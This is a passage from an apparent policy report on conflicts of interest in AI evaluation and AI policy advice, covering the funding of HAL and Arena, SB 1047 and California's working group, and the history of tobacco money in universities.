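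HAL has credited its funding to Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and has thanked OpenAI for free credits to test its models. The main donor to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences is linked to Google through Eric Schmidt. HAL therefore also has industry ties, but it sells nothing to the companies it ranks. If OpenAI withdrew its credits, HAL would need other funding to test OpenAI's models, whereas Arena would lose income if OpenAI stopped buying from it.

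HAL can work on a small budget because it does not need public participation. Arena, which began as a Berkeley project, reported 60 million conversations a month when it changed its name, far more than a normal research grant could support. The university could have kept the project small or found a foundation to pay its running costs for years, but selling services to developers was the easiest way to grow.

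HAL's researchers have their own reason to criticise Arena, since both groups want people to use their rankings. Sayash Kapoor, one of HAL's leaders, co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticises Arena.

### What companies ask in return for access

Most outside testers use the same product as ordinary customers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a few get more access, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The kind of access determines what testers can learn and how much control the company has.

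| Access | What the tester can study | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | The released product | Enforce its terms of use, or change the model during the study |
| Free credits | The same product on a larger scale | Choose who gets credits and whether to renew them |
| Early access | A model before release, when faults are easier to fix | Set the deadline and ask to see the report first |
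| Internal access | Training records, safeguards and interviews with staff | Limit what testers see and what they can publish |

Companies have a good reason to ask for notice before publication. If a university team finds a way to make a chatbot give instructions for a cyberattack, the company needs time to fix the fault before criminals read about it. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for this. A right to approve the report goes further than a right to notice. The non-profit evaluator METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing a condition that readers would not otherwise have known about.

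Deadlines can also limit what testers find. Developers often give them very little time before a launch, and a doctoral student with classes and other projects may not be free to test a model within a few days. The problem is worse for questions that take months to study, such as whether people become dependent on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may soften their findings because they want access to the next model. Hoping for a grant creates the same incentive, and no one has measured how often it changes a report. Researchers with ordinary accounts also risk losing them if their tests break the terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, promises or laws that protect researchers who test in good faith.

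In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) welcomed better access in general but noted that disputes over publishing had already begun. An evaluator inside the company will learn much more than a professor with a paid account, but may have much less freedom to discuss the findings.

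### The 2026 proposals for independent evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but could not influence its conclusions. The proposal leaves open who should pay, because there is little evidence about which payment model works best.

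Kalkar and colleagues choose a payment model in which companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would select and pay the evaluator for each job. Evaluators would record their plan before testing, which would make it harder to drop an awkward test later. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and each evaluation would produce a public statement of its result and limits. The paper cites the Health Effects Institute's separation of funders from reviewers as one precedent.

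Many of the people who wrote the two proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and these organisations would get more work if testing became mandatory. This interest does not make the proposals wrong, and people who work in evaluation are likely to know where the present contracts fail.

An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to be audited every year from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators apply for official recognition but does not require companies to use them. Connecticut will recognise up to five evaluators in a pilot. A bill in Congress would require checks of the largest developers twice a year.

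These rules could treat the same university evaluator differently. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their close family own its shares directly. A Berkeley professor without any SpaceX shares could therefore evaluate Grok, despite the university's stake. The term "financially independent" in the Illinois law might exclude the same professor if regulators decided that it covered an employer's investments or research grants. Regulators could avoid this confusion by setting a threshold for institutional stakes, and universities could set one in their own policies.

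Arena would also have trouble with Kalkar and colleagues' proposed rule against evaluators selling advice to the companies they evaluate, because its paid service helps developers improve their models. Universities might fit better in a different role that the paper describes, checking whether the tests themselves work. A lab that studies whether a cybersecurity test predicts real attacks can do most of its work without judging any company's product.

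### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with the credit rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate how safe the securities were. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. Investors trusted the ratings and lost heavily when house prices fell.

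Like credit rating agencies, Arena earns money from companies it ranks, and its private testing let developers choose their best result, much as banks chose their best rating. Its investors also want the ranking to carry more authority. In *Investing in LMArena* (2025), Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a mark of approval that customers recognise. He listed staying neutral under commercial pressure among the company's main challenges.

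The comparison with credit rating agencies fails in several ways. An agency's analysts decided each rating, while Arena's scores come from millions of votes by people who do not know which model they are judging. Arena could still favour a customer through its rules on testing or on how often a model appears, but this would be harder to do and easier for outsiders to detect. A developer that dislikes its Arena score also has no equally famous ranking to turn to. A business choosing a chatbot can try several in an afternoon, whereas an investor could not try out a mortgage security.

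Credit ratings also had legal force that AI rankings mostly lack. Regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a top rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. Connecticut's pilot gives AI evaluations limited legal force, because a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. If other states go further, companies will have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

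AI evaluations are in one respect harder to check than credit ratings. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, and anyone can then compare the rating with the outcome. No such event will show that a model ranked third should have been ranked seventh, or that a safety test missed a danger nobody has yet exploited.

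## Academics with company ties as advisers to governments

Legislators learn about AI research mostly from academics who sit on expert panels, testify at hearings, sign open letters, write opinion articles or work in a government office for a year or two, and seldom by reading it. The rules on what these academics must declare vary by activity and are weakest for the activities that reach the most people.

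### What each route requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that they received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing. They must also declare whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House added the requirement to declare these roles in 2021. Sludge (2021), an investigative news site, traced it to testimony about NATO by the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, who had not mentioned another position she held.

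Suppose a University of Michigan computer scientist testifies to a House committee about AI regulation. The scientist has $300,000 from the National Science Foundation, $200,000 from OpenAI and $50,000 of Alphabet shares, but has to list only the federal grant on the House disclosure form. If the scientist also advises a start-up, the form must show the role but not the fee. The university's stake in OpenAI would not appear even if the witness were the university's president. Witnesses decide for themselves which money relates to the hearing. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, found that think tanks' disclosures were incomplete partly for this reason. The Senate has no chamber-wide equivalent of the House form.

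Federal advisory committees have stricter rules but disclose less to the public. Agencies usually appoint academics as special government employees, who file a confidential report on their family's shares, income and outside jobs. An agency can instead appoint someone to represent an interest group, and representatives normally file nothing. A criminal statute bars special government employees from matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, so a university's endowment could in principle create a conflict. Ethics regulations lift most of this bar when a committee's advice would affect the employer only as one of a class. An agency can also waive the bar if the need for the member's services outweighs the conflict.

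The UK's Committee on Toxicity, which advises government bodies on chemicals in food and consumer products, has members declare company payments to a department they run, including grants, as well as payments to themselves. Members don't have to search for payments they would not normally hear about. The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. The Act does not settle whether a member is independent if their employer owns shares in an AI provider.

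| Route | Company grants to the laboratory | The academic's own shares | The university's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony to the US House | Not declared | Not declared | Not declared |
| US federal advisory committee | Not on the standard form | Declared in confidence | Can count in law, with wide exemptions |
| Secondment to a US agency | Not on the standard form | Usually declared in confidence | Can count in law, with wide exemptions |
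| UK Committee on Toxicity | Declared if the member runs the department | Declared | Declared only if the member is a trustee |
| Open letter or opinion article | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

Journals require authors to disclose more about their company ties than newspapers usually require of academics who write opinion articles, but legislators are far more likely to read the newspapers.

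### Fei-Fei Li and SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

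Four days later Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the image database ImageNet, opposed the bill in a Fortune opinion article. Li (2024) argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models and should not be liable for it. She also thought programmers would stop building on shared models if the original developer could switch them off, which would hurt universities most because they depend on such models. She wrote that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and offered to help Wiener write a better one.

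The author note described Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" but did not mention that she was running World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, World Labs raised $230 million in a first round led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other firms, and Li was on leave from her Stanford professorship while still overseeing the university's AI institute.

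Other opponents soon used the article. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, introduced Li as a professor and institute co-director in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress had cited it against the bill. Pelosi called Li California's top AI academic. Lovely complained that neither Fortune nor the politicians had mentioned the start-up or its investor.

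The bill probably posed little threat to World Labs, since a company with $230 million in total was unlikely to spend more than $100 million training one model. Its investor Andreessen Horowitz had more at stake. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, described the firm's campaign against the bill as a "winning crusade". Li wrote that the bill would harm "little tech", a phrase Andreessen Horowitz had used as the title of its policy agenda a month earlier. The shared phrase is not evidence of coordination, and Li had long been concerned about academic computing. But she defended start-ups without telling readers that she ran one. This may be because World Labs had not formally launched, although the press had already reported on the company.

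Disclosing Fei-Fei Li's tie to her company, World Labs, would not have told readers whether she was right about California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They needed the text of the bill to check that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her account did not match his understanding of the bill. By August 2024, its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not threaten openly shared models in the way she described.

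### The California working group

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that Li would help lead the state's work on guardrails for AI, with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), called Li the "godmother of AI". By December, Bloomberg Law's *Newsom's California AI Safety Experts Eye Less Intrusive Policy* (2024) was reporting that the group might ask less of developers than the vetoed bill would have required.

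The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published little about its members' interests. *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) gave Li's Stanford post and described the work as scholarly and independent of the leaders' institutions. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), listed each contributor's university or think tank but no financial interests, and did not mention World Labs. California generally exempts members of purely advisory groups from filing the public statements of economic interests that its officials file, so the group probably broke no rule.

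Other contributors besides Li also had companies. Percy Liang of Stanford, a senior adviser to the group, co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power and runs open-weight models. Another senior adviser, Dawn Song of Berkeley, co-founded Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. Light rules for open-weight models would suit Together AI, and compulsory safety testing could bring customers to Virtue AI. Ion Stoica, who reviewed the draft, co-founded LMArena, which became a company between the draft and the final version. The report identifies all three only by their universities.

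Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended that developers publish information about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and the effects of their models in use. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside testers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for in an open letter in March 2024. The table compares their advice with the vetoed bill and with SB 53, the law that followed it.

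| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write one and follow it | Publish safety practices | Large developers publish one and follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | More third-party assessment | No audit; developers report how far they used outsiders |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
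| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Protection, perhaps including contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Shutdown ability | Required | No recommendation | Not required |

### Did the advice favour the industry?

The recommendations were easier on AI companies than SB 1047. Developers would have had to publish a good deal of information, but the group proposed no new liability for harm and no power to stop a release. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported that a trade association for computer and communications companies praised the draft. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complained that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see.

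Wiener also praised the draft. The group wanted more than most of the industry would accept. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless it was amended. To meet the objections, legislators dropped independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law ended up weaker than the academics' advice on audits and contractors.

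Newsom's choice of advisers could explain the group's moderation without any influence from World Labs. He had just vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, and a panel he appointed was unlikely to tell him to revive it. He had also chosen a co-leader who had publicly argued against the bill. Research grants raise the same selection problem. Officials can get advice they like by picking people who already agree with them, whether or not anyone has paid those people. However, the draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047.

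Bommasani and colleagues' clearest failing was inconsistency. They used the history of tobacco and oil companies to show the danger of relying on an industry's own account. They wanted evaluators to have no "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", and thought the public should know whether a developer had paid for a test. But they did not give readers the same information about themselves, which would have taken a page.

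### Ties among supporters of regulation

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He also advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety and co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing. Critics said a law requiring audits would bring Gray Swan business. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, reports that he gave away about $20 million of AI company equity after such criticism. This removed the incentive, which disclosure alone could not have done. Fei-Fei Li, by contrast, remained chief executive of World Labs.

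Musk supported SB 1047 while he owned xAI, which the bill could have covered. Anthropic published safety frameworks and model reports before SB 53 required them, so complying with the law cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not published them.

Philanthropic money creates a less direct conflict of interest. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for people with AI expertise to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Strict rules might lower Anthropic's value or protect it from new competitors, so it is not obvious which policy the tie would favour. An office that takes on a fellow should still know who funds the fellowship.

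### The corporate capture study

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to map the AI industry's influence on regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when regulators serve an industry instead of the public. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and combined these discussions with earlier research into a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, elusion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The last category includes funding research and education, exaggerating what a technology can do, and complaining publicly that rules are unfair.

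The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It took 25 from a set that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. Two people labelled each article separately and then agreed on the final labels. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and public debate, and elusion of law, which included disregarding existing laws (17 per cent of articles) and misinterpreting them (14 per cent).

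The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the forum's articles and 5 per cent of Reuters'. The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

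Birhane and colleagues write that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" linking the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, and they did not try to measure how much capture there is. The study therefore cannot show that company money changed any government's decision. It also provides little evidence about academics, because most of the conduct they counted was by companies and officials. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency rests on the wider literature and their own judgement.

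The acknowledgements list the funders of Birhane's laboratory, including the MacArthur Foundation and two organisations financed by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Some of these funders also support campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. In Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), Roel Dobbe, one of the paper's seven authors, called for conflicts of interest to be declared in regulatory processes as well as at conferences and journals. Such a rule would have applied to California's working group.

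### Expertise and independence

The main argument against excluding academics with company ties is that too few would be left. At the four universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a ban would have left 14 of the 33 AI ethics professors whose funding was known, or one if it also covered internships, consulting and student fellowships. People who have worked with a developer also know things outsiders do not, such as which safety tests it could run in a week and which records it already keeps.

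In California, a ban would have excluded Liang, whose Stanford group helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The working group relied on this index to show how little developers disclose. Rishi Bommasani, the report's first author, also worked on the index. Both therefore had a professional interest in transparency policy that came with their expertise and was unrelated to company money.

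Governments can consult experts who have company ties without letting them make the decisions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, admits people with conflicts of interest to its meetings as "invited specialists". They can answer questions, but they cannot vote on the classification or draft the text that supports it. In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee gave similar advice for panels that write treatment guidelines. It said that the chair should have no conflicts, that members with conflicts should be a minority, and that those members should not take part in decisions related to their interests.

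Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to set for a panel that only advises. The legislature could have ignored the California group, but the group chose which options to discuss, and legislators then wrote a bill to carry them out. Advisers have the most influence when drafting, so a sensible rule would reserve the leading and writing roles for people without company ties. Li could have given evidence or reviewed the draft while Chayes and Cuéllar led the work. Newsom would then have lost the authority of her name, which may have been part of why he chose her.

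Such a rule could not deal with the universities' own investments. The University of California invested in LMArena a month before the report came out, so every Berkeley contributor worked for a part-owner of the company. Excluding everyone whose university owns AI shares would rule out academics from most leading research universities, and a panel can do little about these holdings except list the large ones.

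## Tobacco money in universities

Cigarette companies paid university scientists for more than forty years, while many of the same universities held tobacco shares in their endowments. Lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders can compare the companies' public reasons for the funding with their private ones. O'Connor and Callender drew on this history when they asked philosophy journals to require disclosure.

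### The council and its lawyers

In 1953 a prominent scientific paper linked smoking to cancer. Later that year the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the meeting led to a joint research committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

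On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in a newspaper advertisement that became known as the Frank Statement. In it, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) promised to fund research on tobacco and health, directed by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and advised by a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. In a memo that year, Hill & Knowlton gave the purpose as "reassurance of the public", as Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported in 1996.

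The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, did recruit respected scientists to choose its grants. By 1994 it had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. In a 1992 survey, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied had received tobacco money. Most of the council's grants paid for basic biology, such as how genes are regulated and how cells become cancerous. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (New York State Journal of Medicine, 1985) put the success rate for applicants at about 40 per cent, twice the rate in many parts of the National Institutes of Health. This made the council a valuable source of money for young scientists without federal grants.

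From 1966, tobacco company lawyers made many of the council's other funding decisions. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* puts spending on these "special projects" at $14.6 million or more between 1972 and 1991. Law firms also funded research directly, including projects on genetic factors in lung disease and the health effects of stress and low-protein diets. These are reasonable scientific questions, but they all direct attention to causes of illness other than cigarettes. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal industry documents, concluded that scientific merit played little part in the choice of outside projects.

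Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1978 memo that the special projects were also meant to find scientists and doctors who "might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or in a legislative forum".

### How sound research helped the companies

Much of the work the council paid for was good science, and many of its grantees reported that nobody interfered. Peter Vogt, a cancer virologist who sat on the advisory board, told Science that the council's reviews were as clean as any he had seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Harold Varmus, who later directed the NIH, took a council grant in 1984 to study cancer genes because his laboratory was deeply in debt.

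The money did not persuade most of these scientists that cigarettes were safe either. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed the council's grantees for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* and found that the vast majority thought smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93 per cent of them strongly believed that smoking caused most lung cancer deaths.

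The companies still gained what Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, called "innocence by association". They could point to the eminent scientists they supported as evidence that they wanted the truth, and to the continuing research as evidence that the truth was still unknown. Research that didn't mention tobacco, such as a paper on gene regulation, also served this purpose.

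Lawyers defending the companies against wrongful-death claims named the council's advisers, grantees and their institutions in court. In 1994 a committee at Massachusetts General Hospital objected that this made the recipients seem to agree that the link between tobacco and disease still needed proof. The companies also used grantees in politics. At least nine researchers who had received council money submitted statements for a House subcommittee's hearings on cigarette warning labels in March 1983.

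The epidemiologist Gary Friedman, whose research the council had funded, said in 1985 that it had never tried to influence what his group published, and several of the group's studies had found that smoking was harmful. But when he reported in 1979 that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers, the council put out a press release stressing that the study had not suggested cause and effect. By 1996 he thought he would have difficulty taking the council's money again.

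Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, criticised the council's advisory board for never publicly opposing the industry's position on smoking. The board's members had chosen grants independently, but their silence let the companies use their reputations. It is unclear whether the money caused that silence, since laboratory scientists rarely campaign on any issue.

### Reviews of passive smoking

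By the 1980s, studies had begun to link lung cancer to other people's smoke, which gave governments a reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants. In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, which, like the council, had two ways of choosing projects. Outside scientists reviewed most of them, and 70 per cent of those projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the rest, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one of the studies cited in such testimony.

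Disclosing tobacco funding did not always reveal the industry's full part in a study. In the 1990s a law firm that represented tobacco companies managed a Japanese study intended to cast doubt on the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. An industry consultant published it as sole author in 1995 and acknowledged financial support from tobacco companies, but did not disclose that the industry had supervised the work. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, later reported that the paper had left out data and that the full data changed its conclusion.

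In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how closely authors' industry ties matched their conclusions about passive smoking in 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. The author of a review summarises other people's studies and has a good deal of discretion over which to include and how much weight to give each. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, 39 of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

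| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero expressed the difference as an odds ratio. Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 found no harm and 2 found harm, so the odds of finding no harm were 14.5 to 1. Of the other reviews, 10 found no harm and 65 found harm, so the odds were about 0.15 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same for both groups.

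Some of that gap might have had other causes, such as reviews by authors with industry ties being older or of worse quality. So Barnes and Bero used a statistical model to compare reviews that were alike in quality, peer review, year of publication and the diseases they covered. The odds ratio was still 88, and none of the other factors predicted the conclusion.

The true odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm. If three had, the simple odds ratio would have been about 61. Even 16 is very large, though. Bero later described the result as "about 90 times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is common. In the table, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

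Like the studies of AI funding, this one cannot show whether the money changed authors' conclusions or went to people who already held them, because the model could not control for what authors believed beforehand. An official relying on the reviews would have been equally misled in either case. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded the research, and quality scores would not have helped the official find the unreliable ones. Bero's own work was funded by the American Cancer Society and a California programme on tobacco-related disease, which also had a view about smoking, but that does not explain a gap of this size.

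### Selling the shares

The University of Illinois sold its tobacco shares after a campaign by doctors in 1984, but few universities followed until Harvard and the City University of New York announced sales in June 1990. Alan Blum, a doctor who had led the earlier campaign, described the pressure on Harvard that year in *Colleges Must Eliminate Tobacco Stocks From Their Portfolios*. A local newspaper had pointed out that Harvard owned tobacco shares while receiving $54 million in a year from the National Cancer Institute. Doctors at its School of Public Health had also bought campus radio time to call for a sale.

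Derek Bok, Harvard's president at the time, later said that his wife suggested selling the tobacco shares and he acted on it that day. He did not expect to change the companies' behaviour, but thought Harvard should not profit from a product that did great harm and had almost no benefits. Johns Hopkins sold its shares in 1991. Its trustees considered them incompatible with the university's mission to spread knowledge about preventing disease. Michigan sold theirs in 2000, the University of California in 2001 and Dartmouth in 2012.

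Yale and the University of Pennsylvania refused to sell their tobacco stock. A Yale advisory committee argued in 1991 that selling would be a symbolic act that ended the university's influence as a shareholder and cost money it could spend on teaching and public health. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), in *Divesting University Endowments*, agree that universities are unlikely to reduce smoking by selling tobacco stock. They think most of these sales were also hard to justify legally, because trustees must use an endowment for research and education.

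These refusals meant that some leading medical schools taught and studied the harms of smoking while their universities owned tobacco shares. UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004) reported that this was true of at least five of the 12 top-ranked American medical schools in August 2004. The dean of Yale's medical school told the Yale Daily News that it was not his place to advise the university on its tobacco investments.

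Philip Morris also used research grants to try to influence universities' investment decisions. Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, found in internal documents that the company had lobbied Johns Hopkins and Yale not to sell their tobacco shares. It reminded them of its gifts, professorships and research grants, and alternately offered more funding and threatened to withdraw it. It also invited each university to spend its profits from tobacco shares on research coordinated with the industry. Johns Hopkins sold its shares anyway. Yale kept its shares, but it had its own arguments for doing so.

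Many universities that sold their tobacco shares later acquired them again by moving money into outside funds. Harvard's public filings alone showed about $100,000 of tobacco shares held through exchange-traded funds in 2020. At the end of 2025, Dartmouth had more than $225 million in a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which includes the cigarette makers Altria and Philip Morris International. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that only the University of California had avoided tobacco shares completely, by creating its own index fund without them. In 2009 the university estimated that excluding tobacco had cost it $377.8 million.

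### Refusing the grants

A university could sell its tobacco shares and still accept the industry's research money. Harvard's School of Public Health took tobacco funding until 2002 and its medical school until 2004, more than a decade after Harvard sold its shares. The University of Sydney decided in 1982 to refuse tobacco money, but only if the company would be publicly named as the source. It was apparently more worried about lending its name to the industry than about the effect on research.

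Philip Morris agreed to support the leading molecular biologist Sydney Brenner's new research institute in California with $15 million a year for 15 years. The institute was incorporated in 1995 as the Philip Morris Institute for Molecular Sciences and dropped the company's name in early 1996. Brenner said the change was meant to remove any suspicion that Philip Morris controlled the work, but an official of the local lung association still urged the institute's landlord to end the relationship.

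In December 2000 the University of Nottingham accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco for a centre on corporate social responsibility. Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2011) found in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* that the gift was part of a strategy the company had been developing since 1997. Richard Smith, the editor of the British Medical Journal, resigned his professorship at Nottingham in protest in 2001. In 1996 his journal had criticised two American journals for refusing to publish tobacco-funded papers. The two positions are compatible, because readers can judge a published paper for themselves, while funding a centre lets a cigarette company benefit from the university's reputation.

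By 2004, faculty at several University of California campuses had voted to refuse tobacco money, but others objected that colleagues should not be able to restrict a researcher's choice of funder by vote. In 2007 the university's regents compromised by requiring special review instead of a ban. Before a researcher can apply for tobacco money, a scientific committee considers whether the study's design is sound and would allow an objective conclusion, and the head of the campus then decides. This review could stop a study like the Japanese one if the committee learned who was managing it. It would do little about innocence by association, since many of the tobacco council's grants would have passed.

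### The academic freedom objection

Opponents of bans on tobacco funding appealed to academic freedom, a researcher's right to choose questions and publish the answers without interference. They argued that a university restricts that choice when it forbids a legal source of money, and that research should be judged on its merits. In 1996, the British Medical Journal's editors also argued that reviews of the evidence will be biased if journals suppress some studies.

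Critics of bans also doubted that anyone could apply them consistently. Jean Mayer, then president of Tufts University, asked in 1977 whether taking money from the Carnegie Foundation meant endorsing the shooting of miners. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt asked whether researchers could still accept grants paid for by cigarette taxes. A University of Alberta researcher who studied smokeless tobacco as a safer substitute for cigarettes complained in *Warning* that activists had tried to shut down his group. His subject was serious because some smokers will not give up nicotine and might be better off switching.

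The bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended the two American journals' ban on the grounds that their publisher, the American Thoracic Society, exists partly to prevent lung disease and would damage its credibility by publishing industry-funded work. He did not recommend the same rule to journals with other missions. PLoS Medicine's *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) announced a similar ban, citing the industry's record of deception.

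That record is the best answer to Mayer's question about where to draw the line. Internal documents showed that tobacco companies had used research funding to mislead the public for decades, so universities could ban the funding without deciding which industries were immoral. A ban also leaves researchers free to study smokeless tobacco and publish what they find, though this freedom matters less if no one else will fund the work. The objection is stronger against publication bans, which can hide existing results, than against a university's refusal to sign a contract.

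### What changed afterwards

Lawsuits did more than university policies to end the old system. The 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and in 2006 a federal judge barred the companies from recreating them. But in 2000 Philip Morris had started a research programme with a structure much like the center's. Three of its six advisory board members had previous ties to the center.

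Universities' refusals of tobacco money lasted better than their sales of tobacco shares. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. According to *Heated tobacco products*, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced in January 2018 that they would not work with the foundation. British universities have agreed with Cancer Research UK, a major funder, on principles for refusing tobacco money. But *Conflicted and confused* found that their policies often do not cover cases such as scholarships, donations and grants from foundations that a tobacco company finances.

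Tobacco-funded research still reaches different conclusions from other research. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports that 95 per cent of e-cigarette studies by authors without conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 8 per cent of tobacco-funded studies. Selection may again explain part of the gap.

Nobody appears to have measured whether selling tobacco shares or refusing tobacco grants improved the research at a particular university. The University of California estimated the cost of its sale, but did not measure whether its scientists studied smoking differently afterwards. The effects would be hard to separate now, because the share sales, funding bans, lawsuits and release of industry documents happened within about twenty years of one another.

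## Fossil fuel money in universities, and how far the comparison holds

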